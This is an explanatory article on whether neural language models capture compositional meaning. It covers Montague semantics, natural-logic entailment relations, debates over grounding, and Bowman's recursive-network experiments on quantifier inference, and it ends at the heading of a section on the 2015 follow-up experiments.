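# Syntax and content in language models: do learned models capture compositional meaning?

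## Syntax, word content and compositional meaning

The meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they fit together. Linguists and philosophers call this principle compositionality, and most theories of sentence meaning since the 1970s have relied on it. A neural network starts without a grammar or a dictionary. It is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. If the trained network answers questions about sentences correctly, it may have learned how the parts of a sentence combine, or it may have learned only that certain words or familiar sentence patterns tend to go with certain answers.

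To tell these possibilities apart, we have to separate several kinds of information that a sentence carries. *The dog bit the man* and *The man bit the dog* have the same words and the same syntax (the arrangement and grouping of words, apart from what they mean), which is article, noun, verb, article, noun. But they report different events. They differ in structural meaning, the part of a sentence's meaning that depends on how its words combine. Structural meaning includes who acts on whom, what a *not* applies to, and the scope of a word like *every*, which is how much of the sentence it covers. A program that only added up the meanings of the individual words could not distinguish the two sentences, because the sum is the same in any order.

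*The dog bit the man* and its passive, *The man was bitten by the dog*, describe the same event with different syntax. The passive changes the word order and the verb form, adds *was* and *by*, and makes the man the grammatical subject. It also shifts the emphasis, so the meanings may not match exactly, but whenever one sentence is true the other is too. Replacing *dog* with *cat* keeps the syntax and roles but changes the word content, which is what the individual content words mean, including such facts as that a dog is an animal.

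Syntax, word content and compositional meaning are harder to separate than these pairs suggest. In the phrase *big dogs and cats*, *big* can describe both the dogs and the cats or only the dogs, and the string of words doesn't show which is meant. Word content can also change what a structure implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) contrasts *John finds a unicorn* with *John seeks a unicorn*. Both have a subject, a verb and an object in the same order, but only the first implies that a unicorn exists.

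People use the phrase "content semantics" loosely. It can mean word content alone, or it can mean everything a sentence expresses, including structural meaning, as opposed to how the sentence arranges it. The wider use is better, but any claim about "content" needs to be checked for which meaning is intended, because a network could represent that a sentence concerns dogs, men and biting without representing who bit whom.

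### The principle of compositionality

Put plainly, the principle says that the meanings of the parts of an expression, together with the way they combine, fix the meaning of the whole. Versions of the idea go back to the logician Gottlob Frege in the nineteenth century, though Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, credit its modern form to Richard Montague. Montague was a mathematical logician who saw no important theoretical difference between English and the artificial languages of logic. His version asks for a map from syntax to meaning that preserves structure:

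meaning(combine(a, b)) = g(meaning(a), meaning(b))

Here *combine* is a rule of syntax, such as the rule that joins a noun phrase to a verb phrase to make a sentence, and *g* is an operation on meanings. Each rule of syntax has its own *g*. The equation means that building a phrase and then finding its meaning gives the same result as finding the meanings of its parts and then combining them with *g*. Mathematicians call a map with this property a homomorphism.

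In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the meaning of *walk* is the set of everyone who walks, and the meaning of *sing* is the set of everyone who sings. For the rule that joins two verbs with *and*, *g* is intersection, so *walk and sing* means the set of everyone who does both. *John walks and sings* then means that John is in that set. Everyone in that set is also in the set of those who walk, so *John walks and sings* entails *John walks*. This entailment doesn't have to be listed separately because it follows from the word meanings and the rule.

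In the equation, *g* takes only meanings as inputs, never the words themselves. Nefdt and Potts point out that if *the kitten ate the treat* and *the treat was eaten by the kitten* have the same meaning, no later rule that works on that meaning can depend on which noun was the subject. A system that strictly obeys the equation must therefore discard some syntactic information as it composes meanings.

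In *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*, Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014) gave each word a vector (a list of numbers) and used a learned function to merge the vectors two at a time along the sentence's tree. This function corresponds to *g* in Montague's equation.

The usual argument that human languages are compositional is that people understand sentences they have never met before, and that composition best explains how. A related argument starts from systematicity, the fact that whoever understands one combination of parts also understands the related ones. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used it against neural networks in 1988. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004, revised 2025) adds a difficulty. Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can also handle new sentences. If they do so without anything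 like a compositional semantics, this ability is weaker evidence for compositionality in people than philosophers had supposed. Experiments on these networks therefore also bear on the theory of language.

On its own, the principle of compositionality rules out almost nothing. The logician Theo Janssen proved in 1983 that practically any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by choosing different rules of syntax. Wlodek Zadrozny showed in 1994 that one can get a similar result by replacing the meanings with more elaborate ones that encode the originals. An experiment can therefore test whether a network is compositional only after someone specifies the syntax and the meanings. An invented language helps because its designer settles both before training starts.

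An invented language also avoids two difficulties that are common in English. The first is idioms. *Mary kicked the bucket* can mean that Mary died, which a reader can't work out from the meanings of *kick* and *bucket*. The linguist Ray Jackendoff put the number of English idioms at around twenty-five thousand. One could treat each as a single long word, but that doesn't quite work, because some idioms seem to have parts with their own meanings. Nefdt and Potts give the example of *pull strings*, which people extend to *pull legal strings*, where *legal* modifies *strings* in the regular way.

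The second difficulty is context. Suppose someone paints a brown maple leaf green and says *This leaf is green*. The philosopher Charles Travis, who devised this example, holds that the remark is true if the speaker is sorting leaves for decoration but false if the speaker is trying to identify the tree, even though the words and structure are the same. Defenders of compositionality reply that the meaning of *green* itself may shift with context, or that the remark may be true both times and merely misleading the second time, but the question is still disputed.

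In standard chess notation, *Nb5* records that a knight moves to b5, but not where it came from. A reader who knows the starting position and has followed the game can work that out, even in a game nobody has played before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that such a reader can understand endlessly many new records, although the notation isn't compositional on the natural account of what its symbols mean. So while success with new combinations is evidence of composition, it can sometimes depend partly on other knowledge.

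### Seven relations between meanings

Most of the experiments need a question with a checkable answer, and natural language inference provides one. The task is to label whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) gives an example, shortened here, with the premise *Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected* and the hypothesis *Every big company in the poll reported cost increases*. The premise supports the hypothesis. If *every* is changed to *some* in both sentences, it no longer does, because the firm whose costs grew may have been a small one. The word overlap between the sentences stays the same, so a method that measures overlap would miss the change.

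Translating both sentences into formal logic and searching for a proof would catch it, but ordinary English is hard to translate. One system that tried this found a proof for fewer than 4% of the problems in an early public test set. MacCartney and Manning used an intermediate approach called natural logic, which applies inference rules directly to sentences. Their program reached 70% accuracy on FraCaS, a standard suite of inference problems.

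They start from a comparison with sets. Let *x* and *y* be two sets within a universe *U* of everything under discussion. The two sets divide *U* into four regions: what lies in both, in *x* only, in *y* only, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which gives sixteen possibilities. In nine of these, *x* or *y* is empty or contains everything. Words like that are rare enough to ignore (MacCartney and Manning's example of an empty one is *round square cupola*), which leaves seven relations.

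| Relation | Condition on the sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa |
| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y, with some of y outside x | crow, bird |
| Reverse entailment | x ⊃ y, with some of x outside y | European, French |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human, nonhuman |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, nonhuman |
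| Independence | every other case | hungry, hippo |

Two terms are related by cover if they overlap and together include everything. "Animal" and "nonhuman" are an example, since a crow is both and every human is an animal. Alternation and negation are easy to confuse because both relate terms that don't overlap. "Cat" and "dog" are related by alternation, since nothing is both but many things are neither. "Human" and "nonhuman" are related by negation, since everything is exactly one of the two.

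The same definitions work for whole sentences if we treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. *The dog bit the man* and its passive are then equivalent. *The dog bit the man* and *The man bit the dog* are independent, since both, only one, or neither could have happened. The coarser three-way labels group these relations. Equivalence and forward entailment count as entailment, negation and alternation as contradiction, and the remaining three as neither.

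Relations also join, so if one knows how *x* relates to *y* and how *y* relates to *z*, one can often deduce how *x* relates to *z*. Suppose *x* entails *y*, and *y* is the exact negation of *z*. For example, let *x* be *turtle*, *y* be *reptile* and *z* be *non-reptile*. Everything in *x* is in *y*, and nothing in *z* is, so *x* and *z* don't overlap. Together they also don't cover the universe, because *y* contains things outside *x*, such as snakes, that aren't in *z* either. Alternation is the relation between terms that neither overlap nor together cover the universe, so *turtle* and *non-reptile* exclude each other without being exact opposites.

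Some joins leave more than one relation possible. Turtles and warthogs exclude each other, and so do warthogs and reptiles, yet turtles are reptiles. If *snakes* replaces *reptiles*, the first and last terms exclude each other. We can therefore infer very little from two alternations in a row. Of the 49 possible joins, 32 yield a single relation and 17 leave several open. Long chains lose information quickly. When MacCartney and Manning had a computer pick relations at random, it took an average of five joins to reach a state in which nothing could be concluded.

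Structural meaning arises when a word is part of a larger phrase. A crow is a bird, so *some crows talk* entails *some birds talk*. Replacing *some* with *no* reverses the direction, so *no birds talk* entails *no crows talk*. With *most*, neither sentence entails the other. Crows are birds in all three cases, but the entailment depends on the quantifier. A learner who knows only the word content will get the direction right for *some* but backwards for *no*.

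Joins and flips together can prove things that neither could alone. MacCartney and Manning mention that *Stimpy is a cat* should entail *Stimpy is not a poodle*, which earlier natural logics could not derive because they had no way to represent exclusion. Changing *cat* to *dog* gives *Stimpy is a dog*, which stands in alternation to the original sentence. Inserting *not* then gives its negation, *Stimpy is not a dog*. An alternation joined to a negation gives forward entailment, so *Stimpy is a cat* entails *Stimpy is not a dog*. The final edit changes *dog* to *poodle*. Poodles are dogs, and *not* flips the direction of entailment, so *Stimpy is not a dog* entails *Stimpy is not a poodle*. Joining these two entailments shows that *Stimpy is a cat* entails *Stimpy is not a poodle*.

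### What "captures meaning" can claim

Researchers who report that a network captures meaning may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In the most modest sense, a network captures compositional meaning if it gives correct answers on combinations of words that were not in its training data. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes that language technology has mostly studied meaning this way, by measuring performance on tasks that seem to need understanding. Nefdt and Potts call behaviour that looks compositional, whatever produces it, "outcome compositionality". People's use of *better late than never* may be an example, since the phrase has a compositional analysis but most speakers have probably just memorised it.

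A stronger claim is that something in the network's vector representation of a sentence corresponds to the sentence's parts and to their combination. Nefdt and Potts think that large language models do arrive at such compositional processing in at least some instances. It is less clear how this claim relates to the one about behaviour. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, conclude from earlier experiments that compositional representations are necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. The evidence that they are not sufficient comes from networks that had such representations and still failed on new combinations. The claim that they are necessary seems weaker, because chess players seem able to interpret *Nb5* correctly without them, and a network may pass any finite test through memorization and luck.

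The third claim is that the network's words are connected to the world, so that its *dog* has something to do with dogs. Inference tests do not test this at all. If we replace every content word in an inference problem with an invented one and keep the relations between the words, the correct label stays the same. For example, if all blickets are wugs, then *some blickets sleep* entails *some wugs sleep*, and one can get this right without knowing what a blicket is.

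### Whether text alone can supply the link to the world

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that a model trained only to predict strings can't learn meaning. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use those expressions, which concern something outside language. Conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across all of an expression's uses, must also connect with things outside language, for example by being true or false of some world. The model is trained on expressions without the intents paired with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however many strings it gets.

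They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very well. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes smoothly. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what *coconut* or *rope* refers to, but B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A supplies the meaning. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no stock reply that would work.

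The octopus has to do several things at once, including invent weapons, so Bender and Koller add narrower cases. In one, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code published on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. In another, a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, which is their point, because the training data lack what would make the tests fair.

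Bender and Koller's argument is narrower than its reputation, because it covers only training on form. They say that pictures or other grounding data could supply some of what is missing. Many current systems therefore fall outside the argument. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use "large language model" for systems that may process images and tool commands as well as text. Bender and Koller also exempt inference datasets, reasoning that a label such as "entailed" gives the learner information about a semantic relation and so goes beyond pure form. This exemption is odd, since the label still connects sentences only with other sentences. They allow that one could equally say such a system finds instances of the relation without understanding the text.

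Within its scope, the argument depends heavily on the definition of meaning. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, and the training data contain nothing outside language, not much is left to prove. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, challenge the definition. They object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference (the connection between a word and the things it picks out) is the key to meaning. *Justice* has no object to point at, and people understand *perpetual motion machine* although no such machine can exist. Even *postage stamp* is hard to explain by reference alone. A country might issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and people would recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters for delivery. On this view, the meaning of *postage stamp*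 depends on how the concept relates to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. Philosophers call these relations its conceptual role.

Text carries much information about conceptual roles because people with those concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare recovering these roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite one study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space without seeing colours, and another in which a few examples of grounding were enough to align a model's structure with that of the real world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar case from work that maps word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models well enough to retrieve the right visual concepts. These results count against the idea that text holds no information about the world. They don't quite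 show that the octopus could connect words to things from text alone, because someone with access to the pictures has to supply the visual side of the match.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) traces the disagreement to an assumption about reference. The octopus example is most convincing to a reader who assumes that a word can be about something only through a causal or informational link with it. Without that assumption, a matching structure might provide part of the connection. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others, and accept that the octopus lacks part of what people know about coconuts. They also list better and more robust compositionality among the things the models of 2022 still needed. On their view, finding out what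 a network means by its words requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because its training data and design can't settle the question. The third claim therefore depends in large part on the second.

Piantadosi and Hill's view is most plausible for logical words, which inference tests rely on most. No object in the world is called *and*, so they argue that a symbol means *and* if it combines with symbols for true and false in the right way. One could say much the same of *not* and *every*. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even a language model's *and* means nothing. It grants, for the sake of argument, that conceptual role is the correct account of logical words and that the model's use of *and* follows the textbook rules. No inference experiment could settle this dispute, because such experiments measure whether the model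 follows the rules, which both sides are willing to assume.

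## Recursive neural networks and the 2013 quantifier experiment

In Montague's equation, the function *g* takes the meanings of two parts and returns the meaning of the whole. Linguists write *g* by hand, while a recursive neural network learns such a function from examples, with vectors in place of meanings. Bowman (2013), in *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?*, tested whether a learned function can support inferences with *all*, *some*, *no* and *most*.

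### From a tree to one vector

The network takes a sentence and its tree as input. In Bowman's simplified English, which drops plurals and verb endings, *all dogs bark* becomes ((all dog) bark), where the brackets show the tree. The network looks up a vector for each word, merges the vectors for *all* and *dog* into a vector for *all dog*, and merges that with the vector for *bark*. The final vector represents the whole sentence. Each merged vector is as long as a word vector, so a single function can merge words with words, words with phrases, or phrases with phrases, and it performs all 29 merges in a thirty-word sentence.

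Recursive networks are easy to confuse with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time from left to right. Liu, Xu and Song (2025), in *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat recurrent networks as a special case in which the tree is a chain. In a recursive network the tree can group the words in other ways, so ((big dog) and cat) generally gets a different vector from (big (dog and cat)), even though the words and their order are the same.

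Each sentence comes with its syntax tree, so the network only has to learn what each word contributes and what merging does.

In the plain version, the TreeRNN, the composition function is

y = tanh(M[l; r] + b)

Here *l* and *r* are the vectors of the left and right parts, each with *n* numbers, and [l; r] is the two joined end to end. *M* is a grid of *n* × 2*n* learned weights, and *b* is a list of *n* learned constants. To compute each number in *y*, the network takes a weighted sum of the numbers in *l* and *r*, adds a constant, and uses the function tanh to squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1. What *r* adds to the sum doesn't depend on *l*.

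The tree-structured neural tensor network, or TreeRNTN, also multiplies the two parts with each other. The *i*-th number of its output is

y_i = tanh(lᵀ T_i r + M_i[l; r] + b_i)

*M_i* is the *i*-th row of *M*, and *T_i* is another *n* × *n* grid of weights. The term lᵀ T_i r multiplies each number in *l* by each number in *r*, multiplies each product by its own weight, and adds the results. The *n* grids together form a block of weights called a tensor. Bowman's vectors had 16 numbers, so the tensor held 4,096 weights and *M* held 512.

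The formula varies slightly in other papers. In their 2014 paper, Bowman and colleagues apply a separate tanh to the tensor term before adding it to the plain TreeRNN's output.

### One merge by hand

An example with two numbers per word shows what the multiplication is for. Let *mobile* be (1, 0) and *immobile* be (−1, 0), so the first number shows which side of the contrast a word is on. Let *not* be (0, −1) and *truly* be (0, 1). These numbers are only for illustration, and the numbers in a trained network aren't as easy to interpret.

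Start with a TreeRNN whose weights copy the first number from the right-hand word and the second from the left-hand word:

M = [0 0 1 0; 0 1 0 0], b = (0, 0)

For *not mobile*, [l; r] is (0, −1, 1, 0). Multiplying by *M* gives (1, −1), and tanh turns this into (0.76, −0.76). For *truly mobile* the result is (0.76, 0.76). The first number is the same for both phrases, so *not mobile* is still on the mobile side.

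Changing the third weight in the top row from 1 to −1 would move *not mobile* to the other side, but it would move *truly mobile* there too. No other choice of weights works, because a single weight controls how the first number of the output changes with the first number of the right-hand word. That weight would have to be negative after *not*, so that the output number falls when the word's number rises, and positive after *truly*, so that both rise together.

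The TreeRNN still records the *not* in the second number, so a later layer could use that number to work out the right meaning. But the network can't make the flip at the merge itself.

To turn this into a TreeRNTN, set every weight in *T_1* to 0 except the one that multiplies the second number of *l* by the first number of *r*, and set that one to 2. For *not mobile* the tensor term is 2 × (−1) × 1 = −2. The matrix term is still 1, so the sum is −1, and tanh gives −0.76. The same weights leave *truly mobile* where it was:

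| Phrase | Matrix term | Tensor term | First number, TreeRNN | First number, TreeRNTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly mobile | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.995 |
| not mobile | 1 | −2 | 0.76 | −0.76 |
| truly immobile | −1 | −2 | −0.76 | −0.995 |
| not immobile | −1 | 2 | −0.76 | 0.76 |

In effect, the left-hand word sets the sign of the weight on the right-hand word. Formal semantics treats *not* similarly, as an operation on the meaning of whatever follows it.

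The output of one merge can be an input to the next. With *T_2* at zero, *not mobile* is (−0.76, −0.76). Merging it with another *not* gives a matrix term of −0.76 and a tensor term of 1.52. The sum is 0.76, and tanh reduces it to 0.64. So *not not mobile* is back on the mobile side, as it should be, but closer to zero than *mobile* was. With these weights, each further *not* would weaken the signal slightly.

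### Negation in film reviews

The tensor version had already shown some skill with negation in English. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, parsed 11,855 sentences from film reviews and had people rate the sentiment of each of the 215,154 phrases in the trees. The TreeRNTN correctly classified 85.4% of sentences as positive or negative, compared with 82.4% for the TreeRNN and 80.1% for a model that averaged the word vectors. Its lead over the TreeRNN was much larger on negation. When positive sentences were negated, the TreeRNTN correctly reversed its judgement in 15 of 21 cases (71.4%), against 33.3% for the TreeRNN. To test whether the TreeRNTN had only learned that *not* makes a sentence more negative, Socher and colleagues also negated negative sentences. *The movie was not terrible* should come out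 less negative, though not necessarily positive, and the TreeRNTN moved in the right direction 81.8% of the time, against 45.5% for the TreeRNN. These negation test sets are small, and a tensor isn't the only way to improve on the TreeRNN. Zhu, Sobhani and Guo (2015), in *Long Short-Term Memory Over Tree Structures*, replaced the tensor with gates that control how much of each part's content to keep, and raised accuracy on the harder five-way rating of sentences from 45.7% to 48.0%.

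This kind of rating measures only how favourable a sentence is. Two equally favourable sentences may have nothing else in common, so a network could predict the ratings well with vectors that would be useless for logic.

### Comparing two sentences

Inference requires judging the relation between two sentences, and their order matters because *dog* entails *animal* but not the reverse. Bowman found no existing recursive network for such relations, so he built one from familiar parts.

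Each sentence gets its own tree, but both trees use the same word vectors and the same composition function. The word *dog* therefore starts out with the same vector in both sentences. Once each sentence is a single vector, a comparison layer takes the two vectors and produces 45 numbers that describe how they are related. This layer is another tensor function with its own weights. In place of tanh it uses a function that leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.01, which Bowman found worked substantially better. A classifier then computes a score *s* for each of the seven natural-logic relations and turns the scores into probabilities:

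P(relation k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_7))

The relation with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Bowman's network must encode everything relevant about a sentence in 16 numbers before comparing it with another. If those numbers don't capture the *not*, or which word it applies to, the comparison layer can't recover that information. The network never aligns the words of the two sentences, whereas MacCartney and Manning's program did something close to alignment when it turned the first sentence into the second through a series of edits and worked out the effect of each.

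All the weights and word vectors start at random. During training, the network labels a batch of 32 pairs, and an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the correct labels. The algorithm works backward from the classifier, down through both trees to the word vectors, and adjusts all the weights and vectors slightly. No training example states that dogs are animals, so the network can learn this only indirectly, for instance from the fact that *some dog bark* entails *some animal bark*. Bowman also tried training the vectors on relations between single words first, but this made no measurable difference.

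Montague's equation allows a different *g* for each rule of syntax. Bowman tried something similar, with separate functions for merging *not* with a predicate, a quantifier with its first predicate, and the resulting phrase with the second predicate, but the results didn't improve.

### Monotonicity

Two positions follow the quantifier in these sentences. In *all dogs bark*, *dogs* fills the first position and *bark* fills the second. Monotonicity concerns which replacements in each position always keep a true sentence true.

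If all dogs bark, then all puppies bark, because puppies are dogs, but it doesn't follow that all animals bark. Linguists call the first position of *all* downward monotone because replacing the term there with a more specific one keeps a true sentence true. The second position is upward monotone, which means the replacement must be more general. If all dogs bark, then all dogs make sounds, but they may not all bark at cars.

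| Quantifier | First position accepts | Second position accepts |
|---|---|---|
| all | a more specific term | a more general term |
| some | a more general term | a more general term |
| no | a more specific term | a more specific term |
| most | neither | a more general term |

*Most* is unusual because replacing its first term with either a more specific or a more general one can make a true sentence false. If there are ten dogs, four of them puppies, and only the six adults bark, then most dogs bark but no puppies do. If there are also ninety silent cats, then most animals don't bark. Replacing the second term with a more general one keeps the sentence true, so if most dogs bark, most dogs make sounds.

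To label a pair correctly, a learner has to combine a fact about two words, such as that puppies are dogs, with the direction of entailment the quantifier sets for that position. When the words in both positions change, the directions can conflict. *Some dog French* entails *some animal European*, because both replacements go from specific to general. But *some dog European* and *some animal French* are independent, because one term becomes more general while the other becomes more specific.

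### The sentence pairs

Bowman built the data from 41 predicates (nouns, adjectives and intransitive verbs), the word *not*, and six quantifiers: *some*, *all*, *no*, *most*, *two* and *three*, where *two* means "at least two". Every sentence consists of a quantifier and two predicates, each of which may be negated with *not*. The sentences have no pronouns, tenses or ambiguous words, and they omit *is*, so *some puppy is French* becomes *some puppy French*. Bowman simplified the language to make failures easier to interpret. If a network trained on ordinary English gets an inference wrong, the error may come from a pronoun or an ambiguous word, but here the most likely cause is the inference itself.

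The 12,000 or so sentence pairs fall into about 200 small sets. Within a set, every pair has the same label and follows the same pattern, with at most one word changing from pair to pair. These are examples from four of the sets:

| What changes between the sentences | Example pair | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A predicate | some dog mobile / some puppy mobile | reverse entailment |
| The quantifier | all cat bark / some cat bark | forward entailment |
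| Both | all hippo French / some hippo European | forward entailment |
| The quantifier, with *not* added | all puppy bark / no puppy (not bark) | equivalence |

The label in the second row is correct only if cats exist. If there were none, *all cats bark* would be true in modern logic, while *some cats bark* would be false. Natural logic excludes empty terms, so the labels are consistent with the theory behind them.

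In *Recognizing Logical Entailment*, Mul (2018) considers this mixture valuable because the sentences are readable and a logic fixes the labels. In large collections of real English, the labels depend on crowd workers' informal sense of what follows from what. Mul mentions a case where *A soccer game with multiple males playing* supposedly entails *Some men are playing a sport*, although the first isn't a sentence.

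### Four ways to hold data out

The value of a correct answer depends on how similar the training examples were, so Bowman trained the network under four conditions. Here they are for one of the target sets, in which *most x bark* and *no x bark* exclude each other without being exact opposites (the relation of alternation):

| Condition | What the network never sees | A related example that stays in training |
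|---|---|---|
| Random split | 15% of the pairs in every set | *most dog bark / no dog bark*, when the test pair has *cat* |
| Set held out | every pair of the form *most x bark / no x bark* | *most x European / no x European* |
| Pattern held out | the same pattern with any second predicate | *most dog bark / no puppy bark* |
| Quantifier pair held out | anything with *most* in one sentence and *no* in the other | *most x bark / some x bark* |

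Under the random split, the network has trained on the same pattern with nearly every other word and only needs to extend it to one more. When a set is held out, the network has to apply a pattern learned with *European* or *mobile* to *bark*. When a whole quantifier pair is held out, it must infer how *most* relates to *no* from what it has learned about each separately. This last condition is the closest to what a person can do, since someone who knows what *most* and *no* mean doesn't need examples containing both.

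Besides *most/no*, Bowman tested *two x bark* against *all x bark*, which are independent, and *some x bark* against *no x bark*, which are exact negations of each other.

### The scores

The network labelled every test pair correctly under the random split, so it had clearly learned relations among the predicates and how they interact with the quantifiers in familiar patterns. But it could have done this by learning some 200 patterns separately, which is why the three harder conditions matter more.

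Bowman reports these scores on the target sets in those conditions:

| Target set | Set held out | Pattern held out | Quantifier pair held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| most / no | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| two / all | 94.7% | 0% | 0% |
| some / no | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |

On *most/no* the network did perfectly even without the whole pattern, and on *two/all* it could carry the pattern over from other predicates to *bark*. But when the training data never put the two quantifiers together, it got every target pair wrong. On *some/no* it failed in all three conditions. (The 2.6% amounts to about one pair in forty.)

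Training was unstable. The scores come from networks trained for 64 passes through the data, and Bowman warns that a network that does very badly after 64 passes may do well after 70. Larger batches and a smaller network made training more stable but consistently lowered the scores.

The test sets make this worse because all the pairs in a target set share one label and differ in a single word, so the network tends to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. A score of 100% on forty pairs is therefore closer to one success than to forty. *Two/all* is also a weak test because its correct label is independence, which the task also uses when there isn't enough information to choose another label, so a network could get it right by default.

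Averages over all the test data hide most of this. With a quantifier pair held out, overall accuracy was between 83.9% and 88.0%, even though the network got every pair in the target sets wrong. Most of the other test pairs followed patterns in its training data. On the held-out sets alone, accuracy was between 17.6% and 49.4%.

### Why *some* and *no* failed

*Some dogs bark* and *no dogs bark* are exact opposites because exactly one of them must be true. The network nearly always chose some other label, possibly because it couldn't derive the right one from its training data. Bowman's 2014 slides, *Recursive neural networks for semantic interpretation*, give two relevant derivations, one for *most/no* and one for *some/no*.

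Natural logic's rules for joining relations give the correct relation between *most* and *no*. *Most* entails *some*, and *some* is the exact negation of *no*, so *most* and *no* exclude each other without being exact opposites, just as *turtle* and *non-reptile* do. A network that had seen *most/some* and *some/no* therefore had enough information to infer the relation between *most* and *no*. Yet Bowman's network scored 0% on *most/no* when its training data left out that pair.

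For *some/no* the same route runs backwards. The network has seen that *some* is more general than *most* and that *most* and *no* exclude each other. So *no* can't be true in any situation where *most* is true, but these facts don't rule out situations where *no* and *some* are both true and *most* isn't. Suppose there are six possible situations, that *most dogs bark* is true in situations 1 and 2, and that *some dogs bark* is true in 1, 2, 3 and 4. The following choices for *no dogs bark* all fit what the network has seen:

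| Situations in which the *no* sentence is true | Its relation to the *some* sentence |
|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | they are exact negations |
| 5 | they exclude each other |
| 3 | *some* is the more general |
| 4, 5 and 6 | they overlap and cover everything |
| 3 and 5 | they are independent |

Both premises hold in every row because the *no* sentence doesn't cover situations 1 or 2, and there is at least one situation that neither the *no* sentence nor the *most* sentence covers. Anyone who knows English will pick the first row, but the derivation can't use that knowledge. Bowman's slides list the same five possibilities for this join.

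So this derivation doesn't settle how *some* and *no* are related. For a later experiment, *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014) includes a table of joins where a dot marks combinations from which no valid inference follows. The slides suggest approximating uncertain results by independence. By that rule, a network that relied on this derivation would wrongly label *some* and *no* as independent.

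The model could possibly also have inferred the right answer from other training examples. *No dogs bark* is equivalent to *all dogs don't bark*, which is the exact negation of *some dogs bark*, so *some* and *no* must be exact opposites. Neither of these two relations pairs *some* with *no*, so even the hardest condition would have left both in training if they were there to begin with. Bowman added *not* to many of the sets, and these two would have been natural to include, but the paper doesn't list every set.

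A more serious problem is that the explanation can't account for the mildest condition, in which Bowman removed only the pairs of the form *some x bark / no x bark*. The training data still contained the same pattern with *European* and with *mobile*, labelled as exact negation. The network could have got the removed pairs right without deriving anything, by treating *bark* like the other two predicates, but it scored only 2.6%.

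A simpler explanation, perhaps closer to the truth, is that the network followed the training examples most similar to the test cases. Of the six quantifiers, only *some* is the exact negation of *no*. *All*, *most*, *two* and *three* stand in alternation to *no*, meaning that the two statements can't both be true but can both be false, as when exactly one dog out of many barks. If the network's vector for *some* was similar to its vectors for these four words, it would tend to give *some* the same answer. In the mildest condition, the training data included the four quantifiers in alternation to *no* in sentences about barking, but included exact negation only with other predicates. This would explain why the network failed even when the correct pattern was available. This is a guess, since Bowman reports how often the network was wrong but not which wrong label it chose.

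Bowman offers two readings of the failures as a whole. The pessimistic reading is that the network mostly memorised patterns of reasoning. The optimistic one is that it learned separate inference steps, such as what happens when *most* replaces *no*, but could not perform a step it had never seen. MacCartney's program also relied on dozens of such steps, which he supplied by hand, so a network of this kind could still be useful in practice. But the program could also combine known steps to reach new conclusions, and the scores with a quantifier pair held out are little evidence that Bowman's network could do the same. Training was also so unsteady that it is hard to know how well any single score would hold up in another run. In their larger quantifier test, Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over five runs.

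## The 2015 experiments on logical relations, formulas and sentences

Bowman's 2013 network had to learn word relations, quantifiers and negation at once, which made its failures hard to trace. In July 2015, Bowman and colleagues published *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* at a workshop in Beijing. The paper tests these abilities more separately, in four experiments. The first three use artificial data (single terms, then logical formulas, then sentences with quantifiers), and the fourth uses English.

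The network still turns each expression into one vector and then compares the two vectors. It has three versions for formulas and sentences: a TreeRNN, a TreeRNTN, and a summing baseline, which adds up the word vectors and so ignores order and grouping. An earlier version of the paper, *Recursive Neural Networks for Learning Logical Semantics* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014), had some different tests and some very different scores. These differences help show how much the final results depend on details of training.

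### Relations between single terms

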